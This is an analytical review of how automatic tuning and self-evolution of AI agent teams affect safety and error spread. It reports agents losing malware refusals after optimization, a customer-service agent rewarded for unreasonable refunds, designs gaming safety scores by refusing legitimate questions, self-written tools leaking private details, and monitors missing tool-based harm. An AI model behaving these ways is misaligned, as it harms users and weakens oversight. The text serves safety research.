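Large failures in the bank models don't require a designer, whereas large fires in the HOT forest occur because the forester concentrated firebreaks where sparks were most likely. Gai and Kapadia drew their links at random. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the threshold n(a − v) is the total of the banks' spare funds, and the pattern of loans determines how many banks fail for shocks below and above it. A heavy tail can also arise without a designer. In *Mapping systemic risk* (2014), the number of failures caused by a single shock has a heavy-tailed distribution when the number of links per bank does.

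Real banks do choose their borrowers, but each mainly considers its own interests. An earlier version of the threshold paper by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi argues that banks consider how their choices affect their immediate creditors but ignore the effects on the rest of the network. *Systemic Risk in Endogenous Financial Networks* shows that such incentives can produce networks that are too prone to rare, system-wide collapse. Banks therefore resemble the forest's many landowners more than its single forester.

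Carlson and Doyle's rearrangement test could distinguish fragility created by tuning from fragility that a network has without it. Randomly moving the trees in a HOT forest destroys its firebreaks, but randomly rewiring Gai and Kapadia's network produces another network of the same kind, with the same rare collapses. A densely connected team of agents could likewise be fragile before anyone tuned it, so finding a threshold in a tuned team would not show that tuning had created it.

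## Agent systems that are optimized automatically: what happens to safety

Several research groups have compared the same AI agents before and after tuning. Because the tuning is automatic and has an explicit goal, these experiments are the most direct evidence on whether tuning causes fragility.

### A program that rewrites the workflow

The developers of the invoice team changed something, tested the team on old invoices, and changed it again. Automated workflow search gives this job to a language model. A workflow here is a short program that calls a model several times, for example once to write an answer and once to check it. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, define the goal as finding the workflow W with the highest score G on a task T:

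**W\* = argmax G(W, T)**

AFlow leaves the underlying model alone. It rewrites the prompts and the code that connects the calls, and it can insert ready-made operators. One operator reviews and revises an answer, another tests code, and the ensemble operator picks one of several answers. The search has five steps:

1. Set aside 20% of the problems, run a blank workflow on them five times, and keep the problems whose scores vary most between runs.
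2. Choose an earlier workflow to build on.
3. Ask a language model to change it, after showing the model which past changes raised or lowered the score.
4. Run the new workflow several times on the chosen problems and record its score.
5. If the score is the highest so far, keep the workflow as the new best. Return to step 2 until the rounds run out or the gains stop.

In step 2, AFlow favors workflows with high scores but sometimes returns to a weaker one. With n candidates and scores s₁ to sₙ, the chance of choosing candidate i is:

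P(i) = 0.2/n + 0.8 × exp(0.4(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(0.4(sⱼ − s_max))

The first term gives every candidate a minimum chance of being selected, which helps the search escape from a poor early design. In contrast, the forester in Carlson and Doyle's model added one tree at a time in the best available cell and never revisited an earlier placement.

Such searches are cheap. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that 20 rounds of AFlow cost about $44. *HierFlow* (2026) uses a similar cycle to build the parts of a workflow. According to *SelfOp* (2026), most automated optimizers stop after a fixed number of rounds or when their budget runs out, so they may keep running after they have learned everything that carries over to new problems.

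A log in *A^2Flow* (2025) shows how a search can discard a check that lowers the score. Adding a planning step to the starting workflow raised the score from 0.21 to 0.30. Adding a validator to the same starting workflow lowered it to 0.09, because the validator relied on the model's own judgment instead of feedback from the environment. The best later version built on the workflow with the planner. Dropping that validator was right, but a search could also drop a useful safety check. If the test problems offer no opportunity to do harm, a step that prevents harm can lower the score but can't raise it.

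### Refusals before and after 20 rounds

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used AFlow to tune a coding system and then measured its safety. The system used only Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and started as a single call to that model to answer the problem. AFlow ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the researchers selected the version that performed best. They then gave the starting version and the selected one the 160 malware requests in the RedCode-Gen benchmark, and GPT-4o graded the replies.

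| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems solved | 81.6% | 93.3% |
| Malware requests refused | 36.3% (58 of 160) | 5.6% (9 of 160) |
| Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% (87 of 160) | 83.1% (133 of 160) |

The final workflow looked harmless. It made three independent attempts at the problem, and an ensemble step picked one. This took four model calls instead of one, so a smaller computing budget cannot explain the loss of safety. AFlow's optimization did not reward preserving refusals, because HumanEval contains no harmful requests and counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

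This was one search with one model, and that model complied with most malware requests even before tuning. But Shao and colleagues found a similar loss in a system with much stronger safeguards. They let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B learn strategies from its past work on software problems. On a set of 50 problems, the share it solved rose from 46% to 60%, while its refusals of malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The learning changed only the notes the model received with each request, not its weights.

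### Why three attempts refuse less often than one

A simple calculation, which is not part of the study, comes close to the AFlow result. Suppose that each attempt refuses a harmful request with probability 0.363, independently of the other two, and that the ensemble step picks an answer containing code whenever there is one. A refusal then survives only if all three attempts refuse:

**0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%**

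That is about 8 refusals in 160 requests, and the experiment found 9. Discarding failed attempts at programming problems raises the ensemble's coding score, but the ensemble also treats refusals as failed attempts and discards them.

The close match is probably partly luck. The three attempts are unlikely to be independent, because Shao and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to only 0.1. A model that refuses a request once at such a low temperature will usually refuse it again. If every attempt gave the same response, refusals would have stayed at 36.3%. Differences between requests would also raise the rate at which all three attempts refuse. If the model refused half of the requests 60% of the time and the other half 12.6% of the time, the average would still be 36.3%, but all three attempts would refuse about 11% of the time. The calculation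 therefore gives the lowest refusal rate that the simple explanation would predict, and the measured 5.6% is suspiciously close to it.

AFlow's changes to the prompts may also have reduced refusals, since a new instruction to return working code could make each attempt less likely to refuse. Comparing only the first and final versions cannot separate this effect from that of the ensemble. A tester could separate them by running one of the three final attempts by itself.

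The ensemble may also choose the more harmful of several answers. In one example from Shao and colleagues, the request was for a program that makes hijacked computers send spam. Two attempts only printed a message about contacting the attacker's server, while the third contained code to connect to it and receive commands. The ensemble step picked the third because it matched the description best. But this effect seems small across the whole benchmark. Among requests that the system did not refuse, attacks succeeded 85% of the time before tuning and 88% afterward. If the rate had stayed at 85%, the drop in refusals alone would have produced about 42 of the 46 additional successes.

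An ensemble would be safer if a single refusal could veto the other two answers. The same independent attempts would then refuse 1 − 0.637³, or 74%, of malware requests. This rule would also block more harmless requests, and it would not improve the score in a search that measured only coding.

Results on another benchmark also suggest that ensembles need not cause safety to collapse. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) tested seven hand-designed arrangements. A single agent that reasoned step by step gave safe answers to 29.2% of hostile prompts, compared with 22.8% for an ensemble of such attempts. The margins of error were more than 5 points, so the difference may be chance.

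### Assistants that rewrite their own instructions

AFlow tunes the system before anyone uses it, but other agents continue to change while they work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving if its experience updates something it will use again, such as its memory, tools, workflow or model weights.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested single personal assistants of this kind, not teams. The assistants worked with a fictional user's emails, calendars, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an assistant first did five ordinary tasks that encouraged it to be faster, more thorough or more consistent. It could respond by rewriting its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then turned off updating and gave it five safety tests, all of which it could complete safely. A second copy of the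 assistant, which never updated itself, took the same tests.

Across three models, this came to 720 tests. The evolved assistants completed 47.2% of them, compared with 35.7% for the unevolved copies. The evolved assistants behaved unsafely in 316 tests and the copies in none, but that zero reflects how the researchers chose the tests. They searched for cases in which the copy stayed safe and the evolved assistant did not.

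The larger pool of attempts made during that search gives a fairer comparison. Evolved assistants failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the copies failed in 833 of 3,435 (24.3%). In 514 attempts only the evolved assistant failed, and in 242 only the copy did, so evolution caused about twice as many failures as it prevented. These rates don't measure how often the assistants would fail in ordinary use, because a program kept rewriting the tests to expose failures in evolved assistants. They also come from a different set of attempts than the completion rates, so dividing one by the other would not show how much safety was lost for a given gain in performance.

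Tools were the riskiest thing to rewrite. Assistants that rewrote their tools failed 55.8% of the final safety tests, compared with 38.8% for those that rewrote their instructions and 37.1% for those that changed their memory procedures. In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default. This design flaw affects every later task that uses the tool. Safety sometimes fell even when performance did not improve. When assistants based on Kimi K2.5 rewrote their tools, they became less safe and their completion rate fell by 12.5 points.

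The ordinary tasks in SEABench contained no attacks, and other research also finds that harmless experience can be enough to make agents less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a persistent loss of safety over as many as 800 steps of learning from benign tasks, and identifies experience of carrying out actions as a key cause.

The loss can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues followed a customer-service agent through 100 simulated interactions and tested its safety after every ten. Its safety was stable until the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The agent then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Its safety showed no sign of decline at round 50 but had collapsed by round 60.

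### When the score includes safety

Optimization can also make agents safer. Rosser and Foerster ran an evolutionary search that scored each design for ability and safety. In each of 20 generations, a language model modified or combined the designs that offered the best tradeoffs between the two. They ran the search three times, each with a different test of ability, and used a separate test of helpfulness to check for excessive refusals.

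The table shows the design with the best combined scores from each run. Among the seven starting designs, the highest safety score was 40.8% and the highest helpfulness score was 87.2%.

| Test of ability | Ability, best starting design | Ability, evolved design | Safety, evolved design | Helpfulness, evolved design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 78.0% | 62.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.6% | 84.0% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
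| Science (GPQA) | 32.4% | 36.8% | 49.2% | 86.8% |

Safety scores rose by an average of 79.4% relative to the safest starting design. Rosser and Foerster describe ability as maintained or improved, but the evolved design scored 16 points lower on the reading test than the best starting design. Another design from that run scored 79.0% for reading but only 46.4% for safety, so a developer would have had to choose between the two designs.

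The search also produced designs that exploited the safety score. One scored 95.2% on safety by refusing questions outside its domain, but its helpfulness fell to 49.6%. The researchers excluded such designs when choosing the best. When a search optimizes for safety, researchers therefore also need to check how designs achieve high safety scores.

How much ability a designer must give up to keep a system safe depends on the method. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) compares three ways of letting models train themselves. Without a constraint, ability rose steadily while safety collapsed. A penalty for unsafe outputs reduced the loss of safety but also the gain in ability. The third method penalized changes to the small set of internal features that produce refusals. It kept safety above 95%, while the models gained as much ability as they did without a constraint.

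Including a hazard in the score may still not protect against it if the hazard is rare. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from the clinical research group MGH CLAI, describes a system that repeatedly refined its own method for detecting symptoms. For a symptom that affected 3% of patients, one version was 95% accurate but detected no cases. Among 1,000 patients, it would have missed all 30 cases and raised 20 false alarms. Protecting against rare events adds little to an average, and the forester left large patches where sparks were rare for a similar reason.

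MGH CLAI first tried to reduce the swings with a second agent that guided the optimization, but the guidance overcorrected and made them worse. Choosing the best of all the versions after the optimization ended prevented the collapse. This can work only if the selection measure gives enough weight to missed cases.

### Repairs that the next round could undo

Shao and colleagues tried to repair the AFlow workflow by instructing the ensemble step not to choose unsafe or harmful solutions. The refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 13.1%, which restored only 12 of the 49 lost refusals, and the attack success rate fell from 83.1% to 77.5%. They call this a patch because someone must first find the step causing the problem, and it is hard to predict before a search which steps the final workflow will contain.

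A monitor can catch some failures without repairing the system. Das and colleagues built one that reads an assistant's written reasoning before the assistant acts. In a test with Kimi K2.5, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools. An assistant's reasoning can look harmless when the danger is in the code of a tool it wrote earlier.

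Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found that work on safeguards focuses on controlling what agents store and reuse, and on containing failures where they occur. They found little evidence on whether a repair reaches everything that an agent derived from a bad update, or whether safety lasts once the agent starts adapting again. For example, the new safety instruction in the repaired AFlow workflow does not raise its HumanEval score, so another 20 rounds of the same search could remove it.

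*Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement* (2025) proposes a search guided by the pattern of failures instead of a single score, which could help with failures that an average hides. But the search can only reduce failures that appear on its test problems, and ordinary programming problems would never show that a system will write malware on request.

### An omitted objective, not a measured catastrophe

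Safety most likely declined in these results because the score omitted it and some changes that improved the score, such as discarding failed attempts or collecting more complete information, also weakened safeguards. Omission alone would let safety drift in either direction. When the score or a constraint covered safety, it improved, stayed high or at least fell less. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* provides the best-controlled comparison, because the same models evolved with and without a constraint. Running AFlow twice from the same starting point, with and without harmful requests in the score, would test whether the explanation holds for workflows.

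This differs from the tradeoff in the model forest. The forester knew about the quiet half and left it less protected because firebreaks were limited. AFlow resembles a forester whose map leaves out part of the forest, so that no firebreaks go there even if they would require few resources. Chen and colleagues describe omitted constraints as one possible cause of drift and caution that usefulness and safety are not necessarily opposed. The experiments therefore show that tuning can make a system more sensitive to a hazard that its score doesn't measure, but not that this is unavoidable. They also cover only some hazards, and an optimized topology might respond differently to a faulty agent inside it.

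The experiments do not measure rare catastrophes. Failures were common in the tests, and the benchmarks counted them without measuring the damage they would do. Suppose that one request in 10,000 asks for malware. At the rates Shao and colleagues measured, tuning would raise the number of successful attacks per million requests from about 54 to about 83. If each attack did minor damage, total losses would grow by about half and the distribution of losses would still have a thin tail. If one of them shut down a hospital, that attack could outweigh all the others, but the success rate would be the same.

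## How the structure of an agent team spreads or stops errors

In the tests of automatically tuned agents, harmful requests came from outside the team. An error can also start inside a team, when one agent misreads a document or invents a figure and the others build on it. How far the error spreads depends partly on the team's topology, which designers usually choose for accuracy, cost or speed.

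### Chain, star, hierarchy and mesh

In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. If the invoice team worked this way, one agent would extract the figures, a second would match them to the order and a third would draft the payment. If the first agent misread a total, the error would affect the work of the other two, while a mistake by the third would affect only the payment draft.

In a star, a hub exchanges messages with every worker, and the workers do not message one another. A worker's error can reach the others only if the hub repeats it, but an error by the hub reaches all of them at once.

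A hierarchy also has a leader, but the agents below it can talk among themselves or lead groups of their own. An error may spread within a group before the leader sees it, although the group may correct it. In a mesh, every agent reads every other agent's messages, so an error reaches the whole team in one step and any member can object to it.

### Experiments with faulty agents

Huang, Zhou and colleagues sabotaged agents in six multi-agent systems and measured the effect on four kinds of task (*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025). They either rewrote an agent's role so that it secretly made mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat groups of peers and 5.5% in hierarchies, where one agent oversaw peers that could talk to each other.

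The six systems covered three structures, with only about two systems per structure, so other differences between the systems may explain part of the gap. Letting agents challenge one another's output, or having a separate inspector review the messages, also helped the teams recover up to 96.4% of the errors.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied the errors that agents make when nobody sabotages them. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Their two measures of how much a team amplifies errors give very different impressions. The task-level measure divides the team's failure rate by that of a single agent. The trace-level measure uses the text in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause.

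| Structure | Trace-level amplification | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Mesh | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Star with some messages between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Star | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The last column follows from the average completion rates. Kim and colleagues put the task-level measure at about 1.1 to 1.3. The figure of 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often, because a single agent already failed more than half of the tasks. The trace-level measure did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for efficiency and other features of the teams.

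The independent agents in this study had no protection against each other's errors, because a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The result is therefore little evidence about independent agents whose answers are compared. The star's hub seemed to catch some kinds of error. Agents in a star left out needed information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, and they contradicted themselves less often.

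### An equation for the spread of one false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false claim spreads through a team, much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. Then:

**sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))]**, with the product taken over every agent j whose messages agent i reads

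- **β** is the probability that one message from an agent that relies on the claim leads a reader to adopt it.
- **δ** is the probability that an agent that relies on the claim drops it in the next round.

The first term covers agents that already rely on the claim and continue to do so. The second covers agents that do not yet rely on it, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one message leads such an agent to start relying on it.

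To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to a team of five agents and recorded which of them repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each structure.

| Structure | β | δ | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

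A single message had the least effect in the mesh, but agents in a mesh receive the same message from several other agents. With β = 0.37, an agent that receives the codeword from all four others adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%.

While few agents rely on the claim, the equation simplifies, and the claim tends to grow if:

**βρ > δ**

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its links feed back into one another. For five agents, ρ is 4 in a mesh, 2 in a star and 0 in a one-way chain. The mesh and the star are far above the threshold, with βρ at about 1.5 and 1.3 respectively. The chain can never exceed it, yet the codeword reached 92% of its agents. The threshold describes growth through feedback, but an error can spread down a chain without feedback if each agent passes it on once. A designer who used the threshold as a safety test would wrongly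 approve every one-way chain.

The equation's close fit is weak evidence for it, because each pair of parameters had to match an average curve of only four points. Agents also have no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, so the tiny values of δ reveal little about how well they correct real mistakes. When Xie and colleagues fitted the equation to logs of more realistic false claims, its typical error rose from about 3 percentage points, for the star and the one-way chain, to about 17.

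They also tested a plausible error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, by putting it in the first agent's instructions. They did this in six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. In five, every agent eventually relied on the notice. In the sixth, which arranged the agents in a chain, 89% did. The teams included agents with the title of reviewer, but the title was not enough to stop the error.

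### The hub as a filter and as a source

Hierarchies do well in the results of Huang and colleagues, and stars look comparatively safe in those of Kim and colleagues, but Xie and colleagues call central structures fragile. Most of this conflict disappears when we account for which agent is wrong.

Xie and colleagues tested two star-shaped teams of four agents, placing the same kind of error in either the hub or a worker. When the hub had the error, it spread to 100% of the team in both. When a worker had it, the rate was 9.7% in the team built with the LangGraph framework and 15.9% in the one built with CrewAI. A hub therefore contains most worker errors but spreads its own. The 5.5% figure for hierarchies is an overall result, so it would be a poor guide to what happens when the leader is faulty.

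The containment may be partly an artifact. If these rates are shares of agents, the worker with the error should by itself produce a rate of 25% in a four-agent team. Lower rates suggest that the worker often did not use the error, or that the hub never gave that worker any work.

If each of the four agents is equally likely to be the source, the average rate is about 32% for the LangGraph team and 37% for the CrewAI team. If every agent copied the error, the average would be 62.5% in a four-agent chain and 100% in a mesh. The star therefore has the lowest average, but three of its four possible sources cause mild losses and the fourth causes a total loss. The dense bank networks similarly absorbed most shocks but occasionally collapsed completely. A developer who tests a star by corrupting randomly chosen workers would see only the mild outcomes.

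The hub is also likely to be wrong more often than the other agents. It reads every worker's output as well as the original request, so it has more chances to adopt a mistake.

Teams with the same structure can spread errors at very different rates. When Xie and colleagues disguised false claims as legitimate instructions, the claims reached the final product in 98% to 100% of runs with LangGraph and 32% to 52% with CrewAI. Both teams had a star structure, so the spread of errors depends on how the hub handles messages as well as on its position.

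Xie and colleagues also built a filter that checks claims as they pass between agents, without changing the topology. Its lightest setting kept the false claim out of the final product in 89% of runs. A middle setting, which sought outside evidence only for doubtful claims from hubs and similar agents, reached 93%. Checking every doubtful claim raised this only to 94% and used almost twice as much text per successful run. The filter also had to block false claims, not just identify them. In a separate test, a version that identified them but let them through protected only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no filter.

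### What another layer of agents costs

One way to protect the hub is to give it less to read. In a tree with two tiers, workers summarize the raw material and the top agent sees only their summaries. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, derives a law for what this costs. Suppose a task involves N findings, such as facts retrieved or files read, and k tiers of agents summarize them. The yield Y is the average number that reach the final answer:

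**Y = C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−γ)**

- **C = 0.571** is the probability that a finding survives one summary when it is the only item the agent reads.
- **γ = 0.34** describes crowding. When an agent reads b items, each survives with probability C × b^−γ.
- **μ = 0.939** is the probability that an agent correctly understands the task that the agent above gave it.

If one agent reads all 100 findings in a task, each survives with probability 0.571 × 100^−0.34, or 0.119, so about 11.9 reach the answer. If ten workers instead read ten findings each and report to an agent at the top, each finding survives a summary with probability 0.26. But it has to survive two summaries and a possible misunderstanding, so its overall probability is 0.064 and about 6.4 findings reach the answer. The smaller workloads do not make up for the extra step, because the crowding penalties of the two tiers multiply to exactly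 the single agent's penalty, 100^−0.34.

The second tier helps because the top agent reads 10 items instead of 100. Suppose each item it reads has a small chance of introducing an error that ruins the whole answer. The last two columns count only the findings that arrive in an answer without such an error.

| Tiers | Items the top agent reads | Yield | Useful yield, 0.1% chance of a ruinous error per item | Useful yield, 1% chance |
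|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11.9 | 10.8 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 3 | About 5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

A single agent is clearly better when the chance of error is 0.1%, but two tiers are better at 1%. The two designs break even at about 0.7%. A developer who counts findings and ignores ruined answers would always choose the single agent.

This example makes the deeper trees look better than they are, because it assumes that errors in the workers' reading disappear when the workers finish. In practice, a worker may include the error in its summary, which makes each item the top agent reads riskier.

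The measured constants may err in the other direction. The estimate of C is based on whether a research agent's next message mentioned the search results it had just received, across 16,082 occasions. Many search results deserve to be ignored, and a report from another agent is probably more likely to be mentioned. The estimate of μ comes from 1,012 annotated runs of multi-agent systems, and the law treats every misunderstood task as a total loss. Both choices probably make extra tiers look worse than they are.

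### Rankings that change with the task

A mesh has no hub to protect, but it can be worse at ordinary work. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measured safety and ordinary performance in the same teams, each with four specialists based on GPT-4o. The threat in these tests was a malicious user's harmful request, not a faulty agent, so they show whether a structure helps a team recognize a bad request.

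| Structure | Harmful browser tasks completed | Ordinary browser tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed | Ordinary coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Star | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% |

On browser tasks, the star was the most dangerous structure and the mesh the safest. Hagag and colleagues suggest that each agent in the mesh could see the whole request, while specialists in the star received small steps that looked harmless. The chain was the most dangerous structure both on coding tasks and on tasks where agents operated a desktop computer. In the coding tasks, the chain's agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in turn, and a harmful request may have looked like a normal specification by the time it reached the later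 agents.

The mesh's safety on browser tasks came with weaker performance on ordinary ones. It completed 34 of the 42 ordinary tasks, while the star completed 41. When Hagag and colleagues let all the agents in the mesh see the full history of actions and reasoning, the mesh also completed 41, and the share of harmful tasks rose only from 7% to 8%. But in the star, this shared memory made coding less safe and lowered ordinary performance from 48% to 38%.

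In these browser tests, a developer who compared only ordinary performance could end up choosing a more dangerous structure. They would prefer the star to the single agent because it completed two more ordinary tasks, and would not notice that it also completed three times as many harmful ones. Teams based on the newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any structure and none of the harmful coding tasks, so stronger safety training can largely remove the effect of structure on these tests.

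### Structures that a program designed

Two studies found that when an agent goes wrong, automatically designed teams are mostly harmed less than fixed ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if tuning a topology for performance made it fragile.

*TopoDIM* (2026) describes a program that designs a new topology for each question. It chooses which agents to connect and whether one agent should build on another's answer, criticize it or debate it. It then keeps only the most promising links and drops agents left with none. The program learns by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers and a bonus of variable size for using a variety of links.

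In the robustness test, one randomly chosen agent received instructions that made it produce failing answers to programming problems. The TopoDIM team lost 0.3 percentage points, a team with a fixed debate structure lost 1.2, and three other kinds of automatically designed team lost 0.43 on average. The difference between 0.3 and 1.2 points is about three of the test set's 360 problems, which could easily be chance. But TopoDIM also started from a higher score, 87.3% against 82.9%, and used about a quarter as much text, so a larger computing budget cannot explain its advantage.

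The second study, *CARD* by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), tests a similar program that also takes into account conditions such as the quality of the available models and search tools. The researchers attacked one agent in the middle of each team. On the HumanEval programming problems, fixed debate lost 6.67 points and G-Designer, an earlier automatic method, lost 1.24. CARD lost more than G-Designer, 3.33 points, but scored higher both before the attack and during it (87.5% against 86.7% during the attack). On mathematics problems, G-Designer and fixed debate lost almost the same amount, 3.33 and 3.34 points, while CARD scored higher during the attack than before it.

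These results count against the idea that any optimized team is brittle. Highly optimized tolerance would also predict them, because the designs could have prepared for this fault. G-Designer had trained with the attack present, and CARD had trained both with and without it, so a faulty agent was an expected hazard for both. TopoDIM's reward included no special credit for surviving sabotage, but ordinary agents often give wrong answers, and links for criticism and debate are meant to catch them. An agent that always answers wrongly is an extreme case of the same problem.

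Preparing for only one condition also has a small drawback, because a design that learns to filter out a faulty agent cannot make full use of that agent once it recovers. Wu and colleagues report that G-Designer had learned to do this, and its team's HumanEval score rose by only 1.24 points when the agent recovered. CARD, which had been trained under both conditions, gained 3.33 points.

Neither study establishes how optimized topologies respond to unplanned hazards. The faulty agents failed one at a time and in an obvious way. A harder test would use an agent that performs well throughout training and then makes rare, plausible mistakes, since a program that rewards correct answers would tend to give such an agent more influence. Fixed debate is a different design from TopoDIM and CARD, so neither study compared the same team before and after tuning.

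## How small beginnings become large cascades among agents

In tests with faulty agents, researchers mostly report how far an error spreads on average. The average can be the same whether every error spreads a little or most die out and a few reach everyone. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by following many separate cascades and comparing their sizes. The largest such study measured how much activity a single step sets off in a team of agents. Other experiments have tracked how popularity and cheating spread.

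### Cascades in teams of 8 to 512 agents

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran about 98,000 trials with teams of 8 to 512 agents. Teams in seven topologies, including chains, stars and meshes, answered questions, fixed code, reasoned and planned. In the main experiment every agent used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and the same basic prompt.

The unit of analysis is a claim, meaning any intermediate result an agent produces. Other agents can revise a claim, contradict it, merge it with others or delegate work that follows from it. A cascade is everything that can be traced back to one original claim. In the invoice team, the original claim might be one worker's reading of a total, and the cascade would include every correction, objection and extra check that followed.

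The trials produced more than 1.5 million of these events. Most cascades were small, but the largest contained 1,320 events. Venkatesh and Cui found that a truncated power law described the sizes best:

**frequency of cascades of size x ∝ x^−α × e^(−x/c)**

The exponent α determines how quickly cascades become rarer as their size increases. The cutoff c is roughly the size beyond which they become rarer much faster than a power law predicts. α was 2.22 for whole cascades and ranged from 2.16 (contradictions) to 2.71 (merges) for particular kinds of event.

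The size of the largest cascade grew as the number of agents to the power 0.85, so the largest cascade in a team of 512 was about 34 times the size of the largest in a team of 8. But Venkatesh and Cui also gave larger teams more tasks, from about 5 for 8 agents to about 105 for 512, and more tasks give more chances for a large cascade. If the number of cascades grew in proportion to the tasks and cascade sizes followed the same pure power law at every team size, the extra tasks alone would make the largest cascade about 12 times as large. Much of the growth could therefore come from the extra tasks, without any change in how agents react to one another.

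### Testing for a power law

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so researchers long estimated its exponent by drawing a line through their data and measuring the slope. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) showed that this estimate can be far off, using 10,000 numbers generated from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Lines fitted to histograms gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5, while a better method recovered 2.5 almost exactly.

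Their procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the smallest size m at which the power law seems to begin, and estimate the exponent from the n observations of at least that size, using α = 1 + n/Σ ln(xᵢ/m).
2. Measure the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve. Then draw random samples from the curve itself, and reject the power law if no more than 10% of them have a gap as large.
3. Compare the power law with other distributions, such as the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve.

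The third step only compares the candidates, so the best one may still fit poorly. Venkatesh and Cui report that the truncated power law fit their data better than both the lognormal and the pure power law. But for whole cascades, the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve was 0.035. If the 123,400 cascades in that fit had been drawn at random from the curve, the gap would exceed 0.004 less than 5% of the time. The curve is a useful approximation, but the data do not strictly follow it.

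### Why the cutoff matters

For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted cutoff was 57 events. The table shows how much this cutoff changes the chance that a cascade of at least 8 events grows very large.

| Size reached | Pure power law, exponent 2.22 | Same exponent with a cutoff of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 events | 1 in 22 | 1 in 250 |
| At least 1,000 events | 1 in 360 | Less than 1 in 100 billion |

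The largest of the 123,400 cascades in the data had 1,320 events. If the fitted curve and its cutoff were right, the largest would usually have between 300 and 400, and a developer could ignore cascades of 1,000. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the fit combines teams of all sizes, and larger teams probably have higher cutoffs. The curve underestimates the largest cascades, which a safety engineer would most want to predict.

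Venkatesh and Cui list 64 exponents, one for each combination of four kinds of event, four kinds of task and four topologies. Going from a chain to a mesh lowers the exponent by exactly 0.30 in all 16 comparisons, and going from coding to planning lowers it by exactly 0.22 in all 16. If the exponents were estimated separately from noisy data, these differences would almost never match to two decimal places. Venkatesh and Cui also write that all the exponents are between 2 and 3, but the listed values run from 1.82 to 3.07. The finding that cascade sizes vary enormously is plausible, but the exact exponents need an independent check.

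### Heavy tails on a social network for agents

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote without a common task. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analyzed 2.73 million interactions among 90,704 of these agents over about three weeks and found that cascade sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 2.57. The fit covers only cascades of size 104 and above, and the data do not show whether the power law has a cutoff, so the study leaves open how large cascades can become.

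It is also unclear how many of these cascades involved any influence between agents. Yee and Koh counted posts that shared a phrase of two to five words as one cascade. Agents can use the same phrase without having read each other's posts, and word and phrase frequencies have heavy tails in ordinary writing anyway.

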